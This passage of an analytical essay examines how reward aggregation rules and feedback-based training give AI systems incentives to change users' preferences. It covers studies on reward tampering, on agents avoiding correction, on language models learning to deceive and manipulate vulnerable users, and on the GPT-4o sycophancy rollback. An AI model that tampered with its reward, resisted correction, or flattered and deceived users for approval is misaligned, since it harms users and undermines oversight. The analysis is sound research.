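In the starting data, a first showing earns −100, influenced Bob then scores inaction −100, and the remaining eight steps earn a total of 80. The retrained version therefore leaves natural Bob alone. But it also learns from these data that influenced Bob likes the content, so it shows him the content whenever he is in that state. A first showing now leads to nine more at 100 points each, so the next retraining produces a version that converts natural Bob. The result is the policy that is optimal over ten steps, even though nobody programmed any version to plan.

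Farquhar and colleagues found a related effect in an experiment on loan decisions. An agent had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. When the researchers based the rewriting step's approval score on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. Its training was still myopic, but the approval score now depended on a later outcome.

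### Where practice departs from the argument

The convergence result requires accurate predictions even for items the current version rarely shows. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, assume that every item has some chance of being shown in every user state. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that recorded data rarely cover enough possibilities to find an optimal policy, and assume that users do not affect one another. The recorded state must also include whatever determines a user's response, and the pattern of responses must stay stable between rounds.

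Long-term effects are also hard to measure. Maystre and colleagues, who work on podcast recommendations at Spotify, compare estimating how one recommendation affects months of listening to estimating how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. They made the task manageable by assuming that recommendations matter mainly by helping listeners form habits with particular shows. In illustrative experiments, this assumption reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000.

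They also took only one improvement step, on one component of the app. Xu and colleagues took only a partial step in an advertising system at Meta, because the auctions bring in revenue and the team had no simulator for testing a larger change. Both systems may therefore not have reached a long-horizon optimum.

Even so, one step can have a large effect. In one of Spotify's tests, listening attributable to recommendations rose by 81% among affected users over 60 days. The method favours shows that people will return to, so it works partly by changing their habits. Xu and colleagues describe a good policy as one that moves users into states where they are more likely to buy or subscribe. Longer horizons thus reward influence in real products, though neither test measured whether users welcomed it.

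Other companies use substitutes for the long-term metric. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains that Pinterest's data on whether people come back are sparse, delayed and hard to attribute to particular recommendations. Pinterest's models instead predict actions within a session that are associated with later return, such as saving images or exploring related ones. The guarantee of improvement doesn't extend to retention, because raising something correlated with retention may not raise retention. But the company chose these signals for their link to retention and tested them in live experiments, so it still selects for effects beyond the session. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes choosing the best learned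 policy as one of the hardest parts of training such recommenders.

The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that a system described as myopic is myopic than to believe that deployed recommenders have found the best way to influence people. To estimate the effective horizon, a designer has to look at the period the predicted metric covers, the data used for retraining, and the tests used to choose which version to keep.

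### What a designer can control with the horizon

A designer who knows when a particular kind of influence increases the total score can choose a horizon that helps prevent it. In the examples above, a system that always plans exactly two steps ahead leaves natural Bob alone and avoids clickbait. Choosing that horizon requires knowing the scores and how people change, and another kind of influence might increase the total score within two steps.

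Adjusting the horizon also cannot separate welcome from unwelcome influence when both have the same pattern of rewards. Any horizon long enough for the system to nudge Diana off her couch is also long enough for it to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Changing the horizon changes how many steps count, but the person as they are at each step still scores that step. A designer who objects to Bob's conversion because natural Bob would object at every step has to let natural Bob score the later steps too.

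## Scoring everything by the initial evaluator

If natural Bob scores every step, his verdict on the conspiracy content still counts after he has come to believe it. Carroll and colleagues call this objective initial reward:

U_IR(ξ) = the sum over t of R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where θ0 is the evaluator's cognitive state at the start. Always showing natural Bob the content over ten steps, which earned 800 under real-time reward, now totals −1000, so the system leaves him alone, as it would at any other horizon.

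The rule is appealing because a system whose objective ignores later preferences seems to have no incentive to change them. Influenced Bob's enthusiasm is not included in the sum, so it cannot offset what is lost by converting him. The rule also doesn't require a common scale for different selves. In the earlier example, real-time reward favoured action even though both selves preferred inaction. Initial reward favours inaction there, however high the changed self's scores are.

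### Learning the reward once

Developers come close to this rule when they learn a reward model from someone at one time and then optimise it over long interactions. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a user named Charlie. The developers fit a reward model to Charlie's current judgments, then train the chatbot in simulated conversations of many turns. The same model scores every turn, even if the simulated Charlie changes his mind during the conversation. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may well encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

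The same comparison applies to systems that infer a reward function from a person's demonstrations, provided that giving the demonstrations does not change the person. The comparison is looser when the labels come from many people or dates, because the learned function is then a mixture that may not match any cognitive state anyone was ever in. That function still scores every step by one fixed standard, so the problems described below can arise.

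### Planning with the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies a related idea for agents that can affect the program that computes their reward. It distinguishes the implemented reward function, which produces the numbers the agent receives, from the intended one, which captures the task the user has in mind. An agent tampers with the implemented function if, for example, it rewrites the code or avoids a user who would correct it.

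In their example, an agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function when the agent passes by. Two tiles switch the reward per rock and the reward per diamond between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

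Everitt and colleagues explain this with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first may affect the second. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward. The designer wants the agent to work through this chain:

action → state of the world → reward.

But there is also a chain through the reward function:

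action → next reward function → reward.

Current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, removes the second chain. At each step, the agent uses its current reward function to score every future state it considers. Because that function was in place before the agent acted, the agent cannot gain by changing it.

The function may still change later, which changes the agent's goal. The agent might push rocks into the goal area for a while, then remove them to make room for diamonds. This behaviour is called time-inconsistent because the agent abandons its earlier plan. Whether the agent tries to prevent this depends on whether it takes the change into account when it plans.

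If it does, a longer chain appears:

action → next reward function → next action → later state → reward, as scored by the present function.

The agent scores its later actions by its present reward function, so it has a reason to preserve that function. In the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks.

An agent can instead plan as if its current reward function would determine all its later actions. This removes the arrow from the next reward function to the next action, so no path leads from the next function to a reward. The agent then has no reason to alter or protect the next function. In the grid, it doesn't try to avoid the user, and it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

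| What the agent maximises | Its incentive regarding later reward functions |
|---|---|
| The reward it will actually receive | Change them to ones that give higher scores |
| Reward by its present function, expecting later functions to choose later actions | Keep the present function |
| Reward by its present function, as if that function would choose all later actions | None |

This kind of diagram can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the last two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Developers may make this choice without noticing when they pick a training algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of actions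 based on what the agent will actually do next, may take later changes into account, while Q-learning, which calculates values as if the agent will always take the action that looks best, may ignore them.

### Preferences that affect the world

These results depend on conditions that a computer program meets more easily than a person does. The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must also score states of the world and not later reward functions, which excludes someone who cares about what they will come to want. If the agent takes later changes into account, the reward function must reveal nothing about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

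Scoring by a person's initial preferences can still reward an assistant for changing them, because people act on their preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than his target. If an assistant makes him anxious about dehydration, he aims for three units and drinks two. By his original standard, his day now scores 0 instead of −1. By his new standard it scores −5, because he still misses his target and is now worried as well. Initial reward doesn't count the −5, so the assistant scores higher by making him anxious.

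The same mechanism can give a system a reason to prevent change. Suppose the player in the soup-making game starts out caring about delivering plates, not onions, and that delivering even one onion would make them spend more time on onions and less on plates. Because enjoying onions earns no points under the player's initial preferences, the robot has a reason to stop them from ever delivering one, even when delivering it would help the team.

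### Derek, who wants to be a poet

A system that optimizes initial reward can also change people when their new preferences are of no use to it. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to do so, but once he lived as a poet, he would hate it.

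Suppose encouragement at one step makes Derek a poet at the next, and without it he returns to his old life and ambition. Ambitious Derek gives each step he spends as a poet a score of 10, while Derek the poet gives it −10. Both give each step of his old life 0. The −10 is from Carroll and colleagues, and the other numbers are illustrative.

Over ten steps, constant encouragement gives Derek one step of his old life and nine as a poet. Ambitious Derek's scores for these steps add up to 90, compared with 0 for inaction, so a system that maximizes initial reward must encourage him. The scores Derek gives at each step add up to −90. If the poet scored each step −1,000, the system would still encourage him, because it ignores the poet's scores. Maximizing initial reward can therefore do arbitrarily badly as measured by real-time reward.

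The system serves Derek's initial ambition by changing him into a different person. This counts as an influence incentive even though his misery is a side effect, since the outcome would score just as well if he became a poet who loved his work. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects from their analysis. It makes little difference to Derek whether his misery was necessary for a high score or the system merely had no reason to avoid it.

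A defender of the rule could reply that Derek's ambition never depended on happiness, and that he is entitled to choose a hard life. This reply has some force if he has thought about how he will feel and still wants to go ahead. But a reward function that scores only what happens cannot show whether he has. Derek may give each step the same score whether he wants to be a poet regardless of what he comes to feel or only as long as he still cares about poetry.

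*Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford talk, distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from unconditional ones. It attributes to H. E. Baber the view that fulfilling an unconditional desire can benefit someone who no longer has it, and argues that people who equate well-being with the fulfilment of desires must reject this view. If the talk is right, a designer who holds that theory of well-being can't say that Derek the poet gains anything from the success of his old ambition. Parfit made the broader claim that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, though Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, expresses doubts about his argument.

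### Bob, locked in

Initial reward protects Bob only if the system starts before he believes the conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, influenced Bob scores every step, so the system always shows him the content and keeps him a believer, as a myopic system would.

Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term from debates about whether advanced AI could lock in a whole society's values. Suppose Bob returns to his natural state and now objects to the content. The system shows it to him anyway, because the stored reward function gives 100 for doing so, and seeing it makes him a believer again.

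Periodically retraining the reward model would probably reproduce the old one, because the system has been holding Bob in the influenced state. He will probably be in that state when the developers ask him, so he will tell them that he wants the content. If he had a one-in-twenty chance at each step of returning to his natural state despite the content, the developers would need 20 retrainings on average before one caught him in it. If he never returned, no amount of retraining would help. More frequent retraining shortens the wait in the first case, but influenced Bob's answers still depend on what the system has done to him.

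### Replanning for whoever is present

Retraining at every step turns the initial-reward rule into a different one. At each step t, the system plans the next H steps, scores the whole plan by R_θt, takes the first action, and then repeats the process with the evaluator at step t + 1. Carroll and colleagues note that this is essentially the version of current-reward-function optimisation that ignores later changes.

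The two rules give different results when the evaluator changes during the run. The table compares them for Derek and for the clickbait example, in which a trusting user scores news 5 and clickbait 8, while a disillusioned user scores news 1 and clickbait 0. The replanning system looks at least two steps ahead.

| Rule, over ten steps | What the system does | Total by the first evaluator's scores | Total by the scores given at the time |
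|---|---|---|---|
| Derek, first evaluator fixed | Encourages him at every step | 90 | −90 |
| Derek, replanning | Encourages him at every other step | 50 | −50 |
| Clickbait, first evaluator fixed | Always shows clickbait | 80 | 8 |
| Clickbait, replanning | Alternates clickbait and news | 65 | 45 |

Replanning is better for the later selves in both cases, but it produces odd behaviour. The assistant pushes Derek into poetry, lets him quit as soon as he hates it, and pushes him back once he misses it, because it plans for his current preferences and drops the plan when they change. Inaction would have avoided this, with totals of 0.

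The news app also keeps abandoning its own plans. A trusting user would score clickbait highest at every future step, so the app plans to show only clickbait. One step later, the user is disillusioned and the app switches to news. Even if the app plans a hundred steps ahead, it behaves exactly like the myopic system described earlier, because its plans don't account for changes in the user's scores.

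This blindness removes the motive to manipulate, but it can also make an accidental change permanent. Suppose that at each step when the system does nothing, Bob has a 5% chance of picking up the theories from a friend, and otherwise stays natural or becomes natural again. A system that keeps natural Bob as its evaluator always does nothing, so he has a 5% chance of being a believer at any later step. A replanning system also leaves natural Bob alone, but once his friend has converted him, it starts to show him the content, which keeps him converted. After 50 steps, he has a 92% chance of being a believer, even though the system never planned to change him.

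A replanning system that did foresee this would have the preservation incentive. If 50 steps remained, a lasting conversion would lower the total by 5,500 points on natural Bob's scores, so the system would have a strong reason to keep Bob away from his friend.

### Commitments and changes of mind

The best argument for initial reward comes from cases like Alice's, in which someone asks for help resisting their later wishes. An assistant that follows only her present wants can't hold her to her first instruction, because her next request for fast food cancels it. Initial reward instead scores what happens later by the preferences she had when she made the commitment.

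Scoring everything by the initial evaluator also offers some protection against manipulation. If the assistant soothes Alice's worries until she is content to eat fast food, it gets no reward for her contentment. The protection is incomplete, as the example of the man who wanted to drink more water shows, but it removes the most direct incentive to make someone easier to please. A designer can also examine one fixed reward function before the system is deployed, but can't examine in advance the standards of every person the user might become.

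But the rule treats every preference as a commitment. Alice asked the assistant to hold her to a decision, whereas Charlie only answered questions about what he liked, and the training procedure then applied his answers to years of conversation. The rule can also preserve mistakes. If Alice avoids a food because she wrongly believes it is bad for her, a reward model trained at that time may keep penalising that food after she learns the truth.

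It is also hard to justify favouring the preferences Alice happened to have when she installed the assistant. If she had installed it a year earlier, when she had no reservations about eating fast food, the same rule would have made it resist her later decision to eat better. A designer could choose a better-informed, idealised Alice as the fixed evaluator, but would then need to specify what this idealised Alice would want.

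Acting on Alice's present wants avoids these problems, and replanning avoids them without rewarding the assistant for making her easier to satisfy later. If Alice changes her mind by herself, a replanning assistant places the order. But it would also place the order if it had changed her mind by accident, or through many small steps that she welcomed at the time. Alice might have refused the overall change when she gave the first instruction.

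Everitt and colleagues describe another approach, in which an agent treats feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward function. It would then treat Alice's two instructions as evidence of what she wanted all along. Under conditions like those above, the agent's only reason to influence her feedback is to make it more informative, although this could include questioning her more forcefully than she would like. It may also ignore a sincere instruction that it judges uninformative. The approach suits a user who expresses a stable wish imperfectly, but if Alice's preferences have really changed, there is no single wish for the agent to discover.

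A more modest design would follow present wants by default and let the user make specific instructions binding, with a stated scope and an expiry date. Alice could ask the assistant to refuse fast food orders for three months, or to wait a day before obeying a reversal. This would honour her commitment while letting her other preferences change, and it wouldn't hold Charlie to a commitment he never made. It still gives the earlier Alice power over the later one, so the designer has to decide how long a commitment may last and what would justify releasing her early.

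## Scoring everything by the final evaluator, and what chat assistants trained on approval do

A commitment gives the earlier self power over the later one, although the later self usually knows more about how things turned out. Someone who hated piano lessons at eight may be glad of them at thirty. Carroll and colleagues call the rule that follows the later judgment final reward:

U_FR(ξ) = the sum over t of R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

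where θH is the evaluator's cognitive state after the last of the H steps. The person as they are at the end scores every step, including the steps they went through when they wanted something else. The argument for the rule is that people generally refine their wants and judgments over time, so a verdict in hindsight should be the best one available.

In some cases the rule works as its defenders hope. In the clickbait example, a system with one recommendation to make chooses news. A trusting reader scores clickbait 8, but reading it leaves him disillusioned, and he then scores it 0. News leaves him trusting, and he scores it 5. The rule also protects the man whom an assistant could frighten into drinking more water. As he is, he scores his day −1. If frightened, he would become anxious and score it −5, so the assistant leaves him alone.

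### Converting Bob in one step

This rule gives a worse result in Bob's case than any of the earlier rules. If the system shows natural Bob the conspiracy content once and the run ends there, the final evaluator is influenced Bob, who scores that action 100. If the system does nothing, the final evaluator is natural Bob, who scores doing nothing 10. The system therefore converts him even when it plans only one step ahead.

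| Horizon | Never shows the content, either rule | Always shows it, real-time reward | Always shows it, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1000 |

Real-time reward counts natural Bob's −100 once, but final reward ignores it in any run that ends with influenced Bob. The system would therefore show him the content even if natural Bob scored it at minus a million. Carroll and colleagues conclude that final reward leaves a system even freer to influence people than real-time reward does.

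When outcomes are certain, a system can maximise final reward like this:

1. For each cognitive state in which the person could end up, find the policy that leads there and that the person in that state would score highest.
2. Compare these totals across the states.
3. Follow the policy with the highest total.

The system thus chooses the judge along with the behaviour. The career-choosing agent of Armstrong and colleagues did much the same when it asked whichever parent would name the higher-scoring career. The second step also needs a common scale for different selves. If we divided influenced Bob's scores by 20, he would score a single showing at 5, and the system would leave him alone at every horizon.

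The final evaluator can give a high score to a run they disliked at the time. Derek longs to be a poet but hates the life once he has it. Over ten steps, the best policy under final reward encourages him for nine steps and then stops. He is miserable as a poet for those nine steps, and his scores at the time add up to −90. When the encouragement stops, he regains his old ambition and gives the same nine steps a total of 90. The news app can similarly show clickbait nine times and then one item of news. The news restores the reader's trust, and the trusting reader scores the run 9 × 8 + 5 = 77, compared with 50 for news throughout.

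These results depend on when the run ends. If the assistant encouraged Derek at the last step too, the poet would score the run and the total would be −90. A company deciding whether to ask for a rating at the end of a conversation, a week later or a year later may be deciding among three different evaluators, and hindsight alone gives it no basis for choosing. The initial-reward rule had the same problem, since it depended on the date Alice installed her assistant.

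### Approval after a nudge

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about a similar rule for nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any, as when a cafeteria lists its healthy dishes first. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment afterwards.

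In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers a demanding version of this test, which he attributes to Sunstein and Richard Thaler. It requires that the person still assent afterwards, given plenty of time to reflect, all the relevant information and freedom from bias. Pettigrew objects that even this version is too permissive. Suppose a government nudges someone who wants to stay child-free into adopting a child. They come to love the child and are glad of the nudge. More information and reflection will not undo their approval, because they now value different things. A long campaign of subliminal messages or emotional blackmail could pass the test for the same reason. In *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (2017), Sunstein had already distinguished nudges that produce the preferences by which people later judge them.

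The test has a further weakness in Bob's case. If the system converts him, he scores the content 100 and inaction −100, so he approves of having been converted. If it leaves him alone, he approves of that too. The test permits both, so it can't be used to choose between them. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the criterion is indeterminate for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They suggest that a welfare standard might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the alternatives can be compared. Maximizing final reward settles Bob's case in roughly this way, by putting both Bobs on one scale, and it favors turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

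Pettigrew's stronger test requires the person to assent both before and after the nudge. Natural Bob would refuse beforehand, so under this test the system isn't allowed to convert him. Many nudges stop working when people know about them, which would make it hard to ask beforehand, but Pettigrew doesn't consider this a serious problem because the test concerns what people would say under ideal conditions.

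He also rejects the stronger test, using a case that he and the philosopher Krister Bykvist have each described. The numbers here are illustrative.

| | Score for being a parent | Score for being child-free |
|---|---|---|
| The person now, and later if they stay child-free | 90 | 85 |
| The person after becoming a parent | 20 | 10 |

The person ranks parenthood higher both before and after the nudge, so they would assent to it at both times. But the nudge moves them from a life they would score 85 to one they score 20. Final reward gets this case right because it compares those two scores. The tests use only each self's ranking of the two lives, so they don't need a common scale, but they also can't detect the loss. Carroll and colleagues describe a later version in which Pettigrew has the person judge by a utility that gives some weight to their values at other times. With equal weight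 on present and later values, parenthood would score 55 and staying child-free 85, so the person would refuse the nudge in advance.

All these pre-change tests need a judgment made before the evaluator's preferences change, but developers of chat assistants mostly collect judgments from people who have already read what the assistant wrote.

### When a rater judges a finished answer

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on the assumption that a higher score from the reward model means better behaviour. They also note that outsiders had examined finished assistants closely, but developers had rarely released or rigorously tested the reward models, even though human values enter the system through them.

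The aggregation rule that this training resembles depends on what counts as a step. Suppose each token, a word or part of a word, is a step. A rater starts in some cognitive state, and each token they read may shift their view slightly. After reading the whole answer, they score it from the state they are then in. They do the same with a second answer and pick the one with the higher score. With tokens as steps, the rule is final reward. Carroll and colleagues admit that this interpretation stretches the idea of preference change and assumes the rater returns to the same starting state before each answer.

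If the whole answer is a single step, the training resembles myopic reward, because it maximises only the score of the next reply. But myopic reward scores a step by the evaluator's preferences before it, while final reward uses their preferences after it. In Bob's case, the same showing scores −100 under myopic reward and 100 under final reward. Carroll and colleagues leave open which preferences the reward model captures. Since a rater reads an answer before judging it, final reward seems the closer description whenever reading the answer can change their preferences.

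Other ways of collecting feedback correspond to other rules.

| How developers collect and use feedback | Closest rule |
|---|---|
| A rater compares finished answers, with each token as a step | Final reward |
| A rater compares finished answers, with each answer as a step | Myopic reward |
| A user rates every reply, and training maximises the sum over the conversation | Real-time reward |
| A user rates the whole conversation once it is over | Final reward |
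| Developers fit a reward model first, then maximise it over long simulated conversations | Initial reward |

These matches are loose, partly because the people who use an assistant are often not the people its reward model learned from. Still, the analogy with final reward helps explain sycophancy, assistants' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Carroll and colleagues point out that an assistant can get a rater to prefer its answer by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Each of these tactics influences the rater without improving the answer.

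### Training on the approval of simulated users

A paid rater is usually a stranger to the assistant, which can only learn what sways raters on average. A user who clicks thumbs-up has often just described their life to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on such clicks can do. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had been through safety training, and repeated a simple loop:

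1. The model talks with simulated users in conversations of one or two turns.
2. Another language model plays the users and provides their feedback.
3. The researchers label the especially well-received conversations thumbs-up and the especially badly received ones thumbs-down.
4. They train the model to make replies of the first kind more likely and replies of the second kind less likely, and start again with the new model.

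The conversations started from 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat longs to do something harmful | Encouragement | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about an error | To say the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
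| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The untrained model behaved well except in some of its advice on trying something harmful. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Problematic behaviour also rose sharply in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

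In these first runs, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. One group rewarded good advice. The other rewarded encouragement and had background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the second group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while it advised everyone else properly. It did so even when the background details did not describe these users as gullible.

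So few users are enough because the assistant scores highest by treating them differently from everyone else. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 reward harmful encouragement and 980 reward proper advice, with a thumbs-up worth 1 and a thumbs-down worth −1. Giving everyone proper advice earns 960 points, and giving everyone encouragement earns −960. Giving each group what it rewards earns the maximum of 1,000. Compared with proper advice for everyone, this raises the average rating only from 0.96 to 1 and leaves 98% of conversations as good as before, so a developer who looks at averages will see a slightly better product.

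Standard tests missed much of this. Training often made no difference to the models' scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. The researchers then mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting. The models did score better on the benchmarks, so a developer could easily have thought the safety data had worked.

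The researchers also had a second model veto harmful conversations before training. This helped in several settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, for example by casting doubt on the trip. This harm was harder for the veto model to detect. When the researchers let a trained model reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's own well-being, so its reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether the training has gone wrong.

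The experiment is strong evidence about what training does when feedback rewards harm, but weak evidence about how much real feedback is like that. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic because its users have a good experience whenever they make the harmful choice. They did not train on real users, which would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically doubtful. For supporting evidence from real people, they cite a concurrent experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators on factual and coding questions.

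The conversations were also short. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than training with horizons of one or two. The results therefore come from nearly myopic training and would not reveal influence that takes weeks to increase reward.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

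OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In some cases the assistant's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse, though the company had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

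A modest extra signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a frank answer gets 7 from the main signal and 4 from clicks, while a flattering answer gets 5 and 9. If clicks have a weight of 20%, the frank answer wins by 6.4 to 5.8. If their weight rises to 40% and the individual scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 5.8.

The checks before release had a similar weakness, because a trial that scores a model by user approval cannot independently check training that rewards user approval. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their clicks, choices between answers and patterns of use. The results were good, as were those of most offline tests, but no offline test measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this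 the wrong decision.

An earlier and shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed a focus on short-term feedback that took too little account of how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The company planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so a minority of 2%, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, would have been ten million people.

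The episode shows that training partly based on user approval can make a widely used assistant sycophantic, and that favourable ratings may hide the problem. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its accounts don't show how much the clicks contributed. They also don't address whether the update changed what anyone wanted, and a few days would have been a short time to find out.

### Asking after the consequences

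OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction assumes that people judge better later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption for advice with checkable consequences. A rater who judges advice straight away has to predict how it will work out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction.

For example, suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one set has 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, the shopper expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0. Immediate feedback therefore favors the lie, but feedback given after the television arrives would score it −1.

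Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical. Liang and colleagues instead use a language model to simulate what the user does next and what results, and collect the feedback after that. The simulation can contain errors, but it can run without the chatbot's reply as input. The chatbot then gains nothing by making things sound better than they are, because its description doesn't affect the simulated outcome.

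They trained small models as shopping assistants on 10,000 comparisons, with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulating the customers. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' true utility fell until it was negative. Both rose when the feedback came after the simulated outcome.

The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots about three products whose features were hidden, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to return the product.

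| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The two chatbots' ratings at the end of the conversation hardly differed, so a company relying on them would have seen no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Once people knew the outcome, the difference was large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

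This is good evidence that later feedback corrects mistakes about consequences, at least where the consequence is a plain fact such as a screen's resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not capture a long chain of cause and effect. Training with hindsight also made the model somewhat more truthful on tests unrelated to shopping. But its score on a measure of sycophancy fell only from 0.685 to 0.667, while training with immediate feedback raised it to 0.700.

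Their definition of true utility adds up discounted rewards over the period after the conversation, using one fixed set of preferences. The experiment matches this definition because the researchers told participants what to want, and nothing the chatbot said could change that. Disappointed shoppers had learned something about the television, but they still wanted 8K.

### When the judge has changed

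Someone may approve of an assistant because they hold a false belief, because the assistant flatters them, or because it has changed what they want. The thumbs-up is the same in all three cases, but if a researcher changes the conditions and asks again, the person's answer depends on why they approved.

| Source of the approval | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| False belief | The person withdraws approval on learning the facts |
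| Flattery | The person prefers other advice when both versions come in the same neutral tone |
| Changed preference | The person still approves with the facts and in a neutral tone, but their earlier self, knowing the same facts, would have objected |

The shoppers' ratings reflect false beliefs. So do the ratings in Williams and colleagues' booking setting, where users approve because they cannot see the error. In the political setting, the simulated users arrive with their opinions, and the model learns to flatter them by echoing those opinions. The users in the therapy setting likewise already want to do something harmful when they arrive. The advice setting comes closest to changed preferences, because the model pushes an undecided user into an experience that makes them more positive. But the researchers specified in advance how the user would react.

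These sources can also combine. Months of flattery may make a person less willing to hear criticism, and a false belief may lead to a hobby or friendship that the person would keep after learning the truth. By then, correcting the original error no longer removes the person's approval.

To find out whether an assistant changes what people want, researchers would have to ask people beforehand what they want and how they would regard possible changes in those wants. They would then randomly assign some people to use the assistant for weeks and others to go without it, and ask both groups again. The group without the assistant would show how much people's wants change anyway. Final satisfaction ratings could not replace this design, because people would also be satisfied if the assistant had succeeded in changing what they want.

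Hindsight feedback can help Bob if forged documents led him to believe the conspiracy theories and he would stop believing them once he learned of the forgery. If he knows everything relevant and still wants the content, he will sincerely rate it 100 later. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because it gives the system more time to change the person giving the feedback as well as giving the facts more time to come out. A company that gives heavy weight to satisfaction after six months will catch more bad advice than one that counts clicks, but it may also reward whatever makes people content over six months, including dependence on the assistant.

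A developer could instead show the simulated consequences to raters who have never used the assistant. The assistant has had no chance to change these raters through months of conversation, so their approval is harder to manufacture. But their standards replace Bob's, and they may disapprove of changes he has good reason to welcome, such as a new faith or a new career. To count natural Bob's objection, the developer would have to ask him before the system shows him anything, and keep his answer on record even after he stops agreeing with it.

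## Averaging over past, present and future selves

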